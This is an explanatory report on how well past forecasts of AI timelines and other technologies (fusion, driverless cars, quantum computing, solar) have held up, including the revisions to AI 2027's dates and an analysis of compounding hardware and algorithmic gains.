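
Metaculus does have a record on shorter-term questions. Vasco Grilo, a forecaster, compared its predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple rule that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all the questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Its AI forecasts therefore have some value, though less than its forecasts on other subjects, but scores on questions that resolve within a year or so are little evidence of how well it can predict a date in 2032.

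### AI 2027 and the dates of its authors

*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and others in April 2025, describes AI agents automating most of the research at a fictional company by mid-2027. By the end of that year, the company has a superintelligence whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

*AI 2027* never presented 2027 as a firm median. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In it, he also praises a scenario for the years to 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and lists some of its errors. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened earlier, in late 2022. Alexander is Kokotajlo's co-author and so not an independent judge, but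 these two errors are easy to check.

In late 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the AI 2027 scenario, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such forecasts, had already treated the change as an admission of defeat in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian, gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

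In a post of 27 January 2026, which Longterm Wiki has copied, the group wrote that recent articles about it contained substantial errors. To reduce confusion, it also changed its public model to open with Kokotajlo's settings instead of those of his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's own summary was milder than the headlines. He wrote that his estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and were now a little later still.

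Within months the dates moved earlier again. The group had by then chosen a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. New models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. Part of the change also came from a new view of what the milestone requires. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and he now thought one year would be enough.

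By August the group had two more ways to estimate the date, from the speedup that AI gives programmers and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar answers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
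| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work together and look at the same evidence, yet their medians differ by more than two years and their 90% dates by 40 years. They agree fairly well on how soon the milestone could come but disagree much more about how long it might take if progress stalls.

### Grading reality against the scenario

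In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project graded the predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025 and estimated that real progress was running at roughly 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. In August they raised the estimate to 70% to 90%. At that pace, the events that *AI 2027* places at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. On this evidence, the scenario was too early by a year or so.

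The comparison changed in November, after METR used Anthropic's internal information to study how much AI speeds up research there. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

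The first two gradings averaged over many predictions, while the third concerns one quantity at one company. Progress can therefore be behind the scenario on most measures but ahead on that one. That quantity matters a great deal in the group's model because faster research brings every later milestone forward.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group's separate calculations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and it warns that it published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

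Mowshowitz also thinks the change goes in the right direction, but he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks many who changed their dates were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. His account of METR's study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows how much rests on material that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, and the evidence of acceleration depends on including models that the company has not released. On public models alone, one could still argue that the rate hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, is about what Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected for the year.

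Earlier in 2026, Greenblatt had raised his own estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to slightly below 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people many months, as long as the systems could easily test their own work. Where such tests were missing, he found their judgement poor and saw it improving much more slowly.

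The writer Ramez Naam disputes the trend itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used data that OpenAI and Google had released on the real work AI systems do inside the companies. The tasks the systems complete there are far shorter than *AI 2027* or projections of METR's chart imply. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted, so the gap was widening. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published enough detail, whereas METR's estimate comes from Anthropic. The two sides therefore measured different things at different companies, and both could be right. If Naam's measure is the better guide to automating research, the dates forecast in November will turn out much too early.

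### Why the dates can't share one chart

In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, and the median superforecaster put it at 2047. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist thought 80% likely. If half of that 80% chance falls by 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%, so the year by which AGI is as likely as not is later than 2050. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate medians.

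A harder definition doesn't always get a later date. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, a higher bar than the panel's list of non-physical jobs, yet researchers gave it the earlier date of 2042. Differences in the people and the questions must outweigh the difference in difficulty. Sarma and colleagues found that how a question is asked can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

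Under a looser definition of human-level AI, some researchers think it already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said such a system already exists and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and half of the respondents also thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports in Greek that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has hinted that the company's Astra model may mark the beginning of the AGI era.

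Forecasters sometimes change their definitions partway through a series of forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Her model gave 2052 for AI able to transform the world. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040. Alexander sorts her four reasons into three groups: better language models than she expected, corrections to other numbers in the model (such as the price of computing), and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Only the first reflects AI improving faster than she expected. The AI Futures Project also changed its headline milestone, from the Automated Coder in August to the Superhuman AI Researcher in November, so the two updates don't form a single series. Its dates also assume no deliberate slowdown.

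By September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI had told staff that he was open to slowing development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had publicly called for a slowdown. If the companies do slow down, the 2027 forecast dates could pass without human-level AI even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

None of the main forecast series has resolved. By the end of 2024, researchers' dates had moved five years earlier, and nobody has published a newer survey in that series. The Metaculus dates stopped moving much in 2023, while the *AI 2027* dates were still changing in November 2026. The *AI 2027* forecast will be the first to come due, at the end of 2027.

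## Which technologies arrived late, and does the pattern survive counting them?

Many technologies have arrived later than forecast, and some, such as fusion power, still haven't arrived. Studies that scored whole sets of old forecasts don't support the idea that technologies generally arrive earlier than forecast. Among the predicted events that happened, about as many came early as late, and some predicted events never happened. Forecasters have still underestimated AI since 2021, but those errors need an explanation specific to AI.

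### How people choose their examples

The blog essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* predicts that AI will follow the same path as COVID and solar power. People who extrapolated exponential growth foresaw the spread of COVID while newspapers were urging calm, and forecasters underestimated solar power because they overlooked its growth rate. Growth continued in both cases. The essay acknowledges that AI progress might level off, but it describes no technology whose growth did, so readers can't tell from it how often this way of forecasting fails.

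Collections can be just as biased toward late arrivals. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 people who set deadlines for AI between 1950 and 2025 that had passed unmet by August 2026. All but one expected the technology too soon. Including only missed deadlines almost guarantees this result, because someone who expects a machine in 2050 and sees it in 2026 hasn't missed a deadline. Keenable describes its list as a curated sample, not a census.

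Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy found the same habit in arguments about whether long-range forecasting works at all. People who think it does quote a few forecasts that look prescient, and people who think it doesn't quote a few that failed badly, as Muehlhauser (2019) observes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

Readers hear more about technologies that arrive early, because an early arrival is news. When a forecast date passes without the technology, usually nothing newsworthy happens, and the forecaster may already have named a later date. Published forecasts, however, probably lean toward dates that are too soon. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests this is because optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

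### Thinking machines by 1985

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool 30% of judges in a short typed conversation. Chatbots managed this convincingly only in the 2020s. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses this prediction.

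Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built some of the first AI programs and were among the best-informed people in the world on the subject. In 1957 they said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost forty years after the forecast. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

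*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. By 2012, 15 of those dates had passed, and all 15 predictions had failed. About a third of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the failed predictions had shown a similar pattern when people made them.

All 15 forecasts failed, but that is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. They all predicted the same event, which hadn't happened, so they could only have been too early. The earliest predicted dates also come due first, so a forecast of 2060 had not yet been tested.

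Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, a result that people still repeat. It rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had almost certainly misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction as a column recording who was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, was on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

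| Group | Put AI 10–25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People working on general AI expected it soonest, which fits the idea that optimists choose the field. Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", so the percentages are only a rough guide.

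### Driverless cars and fusion power

Companies made most of the forecasts about driverless cars, often with a product to sell. Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars working for ride-hailing services in 2021, but in 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company building the system. General Motors planned a large driverless taxi service for 2019, postponed it, and stopped funding it in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but neither happened on time.

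Waymo, a sister company of Google, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was running in several American cities. A forecast of "a driverless taxi that the public can hail somewhere by 2021" would have been right. The forecasts that failed were about large numbers of cars in many places.

Fusion has a longer record of missed dates. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that a way to control fusion energy would be found within two decades. ITER, the international experimental reactor in France, was due to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. Its managers moved the date to 2025 and then, in 2024, announced a plan to start research in 2034, when ITER will still not generate electricity. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a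 fuel pellet, aimed to get more energy out of the pellet than the lasers delivered. Its target date was 2012, and it succeeded in December 2022.

Fusion forecasts often assumed a certain level of funding. In 1976 American officials drew up a plan that put a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on how much the government spent. The plan gave no date for the lowest budget, and by the 1990s actual spending had fallen below that level. Anyone who cites 1990 as a failed forecast should also mention the budget it assumed, though nobody can know whether that budget would have been enough.

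### The quantum dates that lapsed

Quantum computing has also missed some predicted dates. *The Perpetual "5-10 Years Away" Pattern*, an interactive teaching graphic, plots six predictions of useful quantum computing, none of which came true, and compares the field with fusion. The six were chosen to illustrate a pattern, so they can't establish that the pattern exists. They also don't represent the whole field, since most quantum experts surveyed in 2021 didn't expect a code-breaking machine within five years.

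Company roadmaps are easier to check, because they name a product and a year. Google's quantum team planned to show by the end of 2017 that its machine could do a calculation beyond the reach of ordinary computers, and published such a result in October 2019. Rigetti, an American start-up, announced in August 2018 that it would build a 128-qubit machine within a year. More than three years later, its largest machine had 80 qubits. Microsoft said in 2018 that it would have a commercial quantum computer within five years. It was relying on an unusual kind of qubit, and in 2021 researchers withdrew their paper on a central experiment with that qubit.

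But IBM kept to its schedule. In 2020 it promised chips of 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and it unveiled each in the promised year. A list of quantum companies' broken promises would leave this out, and so would a list of surprises, because a forecast that comes true on time is not very newsworthy.

### Sets of forecasts scored as a whole

A fairer test is to take a whole set of old forecasts and score every one that can be checked. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) did this for about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Carie Mullins, one of the team, later applied the method to forecasts at least ten years ahead in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a report for Open Philanthropy. Those forecasts came from 16 documents, published between 1964 and 2000, on technology, population, the economy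 and other subjects.

Two studies each scored forecasts for a single target year. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had experts grade the 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti had ten senior US Army scientists grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020.

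| Study | Forecasts scored | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 1–10 | Event came within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same set) | 11 or more | As above | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | As above | 35% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Graders judged that it had happened | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |

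Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 counts as right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti used a much looser standard. A technology counted if anyone in a developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally, however few existed. They chose this standard because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it. Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the different rules, not the forecasters' skill.

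Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how long an event would take, and Mullins found the same in her set of long-range forecasts. These results are the most direct evidence on whether technology tends to arrive earlier than forecast, but they probably understate how often it arrives late, because they leave out events that still haven't happened, all of which are late.

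The four studies also leave out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since an unforeseen weapon can do as much harm as a forecast one that fails to appear. Unforeseen technologies are in effect the earliest arrivals of all, so the studies miss both early and late cases, and nobody knows which group is larger.

Kahn and Wiener are the clearest example of overconfidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that the innovations on their list would come before 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they meant this as a probability, because they also gave a list of "less likely" innovations with odds of up to about 83%. On that reading, they expected more than 90 of the 100 innovations to arrive by 2000, and about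 45 did. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. More recent experts have also been overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, write that reviews often find the actual cost or performance of a technology outside the range that experts gave.

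In Mullins' most quoted result, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time (38 of 80), while those that collected expert opinions succeeded 16% of the time (10 of 61). The comparison is weaker than it looks because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. That report was also hard to score. For example, it forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942.

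Vague wording makes many old forecasts hard to score. The 1964 report expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that what became the internet grew steadily, so this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The forecast could count as early, on time or late. Mullins could check only 435 of 761 forecasts. Muehlhauser, who commissioned her study, concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from these exercises, partly because the forecasters rarely gave probabilities and there is seldom a simple method to compare their forecasts with. His caution seems right for the exact percentages, but it applies less to the direction of the errors, on which the two studies that measured it agree.

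### Solar costs and the experts

Energy is the best-documented field outside computing in which progress beat the forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Some forecasts came from asking experts for probabilities, and others came from two simple rules. Moore's law holds that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, while Wright's law holds that they fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles.

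The rules, which extended past trends, gave median forecasts closer to the actual costs than the experts did, and their ranges included those costs more often. But both the rules and the experts underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies.

Solar is the famous example. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, the costs of solar panels, wind power and batteries have fallen by around 10% a year, or about two-thirds in a decade. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that much. If he is right, some experts' private forecasts may be better than the ones they publish.

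Coal, oil and gas, unlike solar, have shown no lasting fall in real price over 140 years. Both groups in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon removal. Even solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 because of a shortage of polysilicon, the main raw material for panels. The solar case is good evidence that experts can underrate a steady trend, but not that they underrate energy technology as a whole.

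### What might separate the early cases from the late ones

Three explanations are often given for why some technologies arrive earlier than forecast and others later. Forecasters may underestimate results on narrow tests and overestimate how quickly a technology spreads. Technologies that get cheaper as more are made may arrive early, while single large projects arrive late. Or money may explain the difference. The classifications below are rough.

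| Case | Compared with forecasts | Measured by a test or a price | Cheaper with repetition | Heavy funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on MATH, 2022 | Early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | Higher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Solar costs | Fell faster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computer chess champion | Late | Yes | Yes | No |
| Green hydrogen cost, 2024 | Late | Yes | Partly | Some |
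| Driverless cars | Late | No | Partly | Yes |
| Carbon removal from air, 2024 | Late | No | Not yet | No |
| Fusion power | Late | No | No | Less than planned |

The difference between tests and the world explains driverless cars well, since the technology worked in one suburb long before it worked in many cities. It may also explain part of the gap between Kott and Perconti's high score and the others, because they asked only whether a system existed. But it doesn't explain AI revenue, which depends on people using the systems and beat its forecast by more than any test score in the same survey. It also doesn't explain chess, where the rules are clear and the forecast was still thirty years off. Solar is hard to fit as well. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most models combining the economy and climate also underestimated how fast renewable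 energy would spread, while Quartz reported that adoption had lagged behind the fall in costs. Both can be true, since a technology can spread faster than modellers expected but still more slowly than its price would justify.

Falling unit costs fit more of the cases. All three cases that beat their forecasts depend on chips or panels made in huge numbers, while fusion depends on a few enormous machines. The scored sets of forecasts offer some independent support. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about gathering and processing information scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright's graders judged about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. He suggests that computers were already visibly getting better and cheaper in 1967, so people could extend the trend.

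If the trend in computing was easy to see, forecasters should have been about right, as those in 1967 were, but that doesn't explain early arrivals. A steady trend produces early arrivals only if people know about it and expect less, as they did with solar, or if something else speeds it up. Computers also got cheaper throughout the forty years between Simon and Newell's forecast of a chess champion and Deep Blue's victory. Cheaper chips contributed to that victory, but nobody could use the trend to predict its date.

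Taken alone, money is the weakest of the three explanations. It fits fusion, which got less than its planners wanted and came late, and AI and solar, which got a great deal and came early. But investors also put many billions into driverless cars, which still came late. Heavy spending may also be a result of fast progress as well as a reason for it, because early success attracts funding.

In the table, every case that beat its forecast has both falling unit costs and heavy funding, and no late case clearly has both. That is suggestive, but with eight cases and three features, some combination would fit almost any outcome. These eight cases are also in the table because their outcomes were already known, the same selection problem that makes lists of surprises unreliable. A proper test would classify technologies now and later check whether they arrived before or after their forecast dates.

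Quantum computing would be useful to include because it doesn't fall neatly on either side. Its chips are made much like ordinary ones, which might let costs fall with repetition, but a code-breaking machine would be a single large installation, more like a fusion reactor than a solar panel. IBM's and Rigetti's records also differ on the same narrow measure, the number of qubits on a machine, so being easy to measure did not make the target easy to forecast.

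## Do compounding gains explain the early arrivals?

Compounding gains explain some of the forecasts that predicted arrival too late, where forecasters left out a source of progress or underestimated its growth rate. The best-documented example is a 2020 AI forecast, which assumed that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%. Compounding is a weaker explanation for the AI forecasts that were too low in 2025 and 2026, when overall progress was fast but steady.

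### Why the gains multiply

A technology becomes possible when engineers can supply what the task requires, and both the supply and the requirement can change. If quantum computers grow 64-fold while better methods cut the number of qubits needed 20-fold, the ratio of qubits needed to qubits available falls 1,280-fold (64 × 20). A forecaster who adds the two gains gets 84, and one who assumes that methods won't improve gets 64. Both will predict too late a date.

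*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of programs from around 2001 and 2020 that solve planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Better algorithms made the programs about 50 times faster and better hardware made them 20 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1,000 times.

Let G be the gap, meaning how many times more the task needs than today's machines supply. Let h be the factor by which hardware grows each year, and a the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the remaining gap is G / (ha)^t, which reaches 1 when

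t = ln G / ln(ha)

The forecast arrival time depends on the logarithm of the gap, G, so a forecaster can misjudge G tenfold and still be only a few years out. An error in the growth rates matters more because it repeats every year.

### A worked example for quantum computing

Gidney's 2025 design for breaking RSA-2048 needs about a million qubits, about 10,000 times as many as the 105 in Google's Willow processor. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of qubits on the best machine doubles every year with no loss of quality. The gap then closes in 13.3 years if the requirement stays at a million, or in 7.7 years if the requirement keeps falling as it did between Google's 2019 and 2025 estimates, by a factor of 20 in six years, or 1.65 a year.

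In his 2023 slides, Bernstein called leaving out that second factor a common mistake. A forecaster who already allows for a 1.65-fold yearly fall has no reason to bring the date forward when someone publishes a better method, unless the improvement is larger than usual.

The 20-fold figure overstates algorithmic progress, though, because the newer design also runs for much longer. Qubit-hours fell by only about 5% a year, and at that rate the gap would take 12.4 years to close. Between 2012 and 2025 they fell about 240-fold, or by a factor of 1.5 a year, which would close the gap in 8.3 years. But designers can't keep saving qubits by running for longer. Gidney's machine already needs five days, and another slowdown like the last one would stretch that to about 80 days.

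A comparison by Babbush and colleagues shows how misleading a count of logical qubits can be. The published design that breaks a 256-bit elliptic curve with the fewest logical qubits needs 1,100, slightly fewer than the 1,200 in their own design. But it takes more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, against 90 million in theirs, so it would need a very large number of physical qubits and an extremely long running time.

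The 7.7-year figure also depends on the requirement falling 47-fold, to about 21,000 qubits, on the hardware that Gidney assumed, where he saw no way to get even a tenfold cut. If the savings stop at tenfold, the gap takes 10 years to close. The 2026 designs with larger cuts rely on other hardware, where qubit counts may grow at a different rate. The example also holds qubit quality fixed, and better qubits would bring the date forward.

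*As expensive as a plane flight* (Bernstein, 2025, cr.yp.to blog) explains why steady gains can look like no progress at all. Bernstein argues that the numbers quantum computers can factor will stay tiny until a machine has enough reliable qubits for error correction. After that, he expects RSA-1024 to fall suddenly and RSA-2048 soon afterwards. Similarly, a graph of the greatest height at which anything had landed would have been flat before the first Moon landing, while graphs of rocket power and control would have shown the progress. Bernstein is answering Peter Gutmann, a critic of the field, who extrapolated from the size of the numbers factored so far and concluded that breaking RSA-2048 was thousands of years away. Bernstein's argument is sound, but the jump he predicts has not happened yet.

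### Training compute and algorithmic progress in AI

In AI, h is the yearly growth in training compute and a is the yearly gain in efficiency, which reduces the compute needed for the same performance. Their product is the yearly growth in what forecasters call effective compute.

Training compute is fairly easy to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models, and estimates for the leading models are as high as about 5 times a year.

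Efficiency is much harder to measure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text, and fitted an equation relating a model's errors to its size, training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly 3 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) instead used scores on many benchmarks and put the gain at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

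This is how long effective compute would take to grow 10,000-fold if training compute grows 5 times a year:

| Algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times a year | 5.7 |
| 3 times a year (2024 estimate) | 15 times a year | 3.4 |
| 6 times a year (2025 estimate) | 30 times a year | 2.7 |
| 50 times a year (top of the 2025 range) | 250 times a year | 1.7 |

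Ignoring algorithms makes the forecast more than two years too long. But the two central estimates differ by only eight months, so a forecaster who includes them at all does fairly well.

The formula also assumes that the factors are independent, but Gundlach and colleagues found that they are not. They trained small language models with various modern improvements removed, one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a model with all the improvements would be 21.7 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured figure was 7.9 because the gains from several improvements partly overlapped.

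Some gains also depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. By extrapolation, the advantage was about 77 times at the training scale common in 2017. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale), and both were worth more on larger models. Part of what looks like steady discovery may therefore result from growing budgets. If budgets stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow.

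### The biological anchors forecast of 2020

Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which gave 2052 as the median date for AI able to transform the world, is the clearest case of a compounding model that went wrong. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much.

For the first part she used the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI lists her six "anchors", each a different answer to the question of how much calculation it took to produce a brain or would take to match one:

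| Anchor | Basis | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | Same, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Same, feedback over up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
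| Evolution | All activity of neurons in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

For the second part, she assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and then level off. Spending would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economy. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. These assumptions gave an 8% chance before 2030 and 47% before 2050.

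The anchors, which critics mostly attacked, turned out not to matter much, even though they range over 13 orders of magnitude. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The logarithm in the formula also reduces their effect.

The assumed growth rates were too low. Tom Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's to include the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it had grown 10.7 times. They were close on spending and the price of compute but didn't account for companies running each training job for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 1.3 times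 a year when the measured figure was 3.0.

Dividing out the algorithms implies that they expected raw compute to grow about 2.8 times a year, against an actual 3.6. The table applies the formula to a trillionfold gap, roughly the distance from GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, to the middle of Cotra's anchors:

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 times a year | 21.6 |
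| Raw compute corrected | 4.7 times a year | 17.9 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 times a year | 13.0 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times a year | 11.7 |

Cotra's own model gave a later date than the first row because she assumed growth would slow after 2025. Even so, as Alexander says, correcting the algorithmic rate alone removes most of the error. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the forecast moved to about 2030. Only about half of that change came from the growth rates, and the rest came from his estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already do, which is much harder to check.

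Cotra had written that she based the low figure on "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, which found that matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can't work directly on a transformative system that nobody has built, as they can on a narrow, well-defined test.

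Her argument was reasonable, but it led her to adjust the rate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. The adjustment was not the main error, though. Without it, the rate would have been about 1.7 times a year and the trillionfold gap would have taken 18 years to close, still more than six years longer than the corrected figures give.

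The model also treated these rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this. He had two more years of data and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. A range that included a threefold improvement a year would have produced more early dates. With fixed rates, the model gave less than a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive by the date Alexander says the typical forecaster now expects.

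A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have led Cotra to a respectable-sounding date, in which case she would have offset a higher algorithmic rate by adjusting something else. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose another rate because the study she used was the only one of its kind. The reader pointed out that she later brought her date forward by changing several other things, so she did have room for choice. Nobody can settle this from the published model, and the answer doesn't affect the arithmetic.

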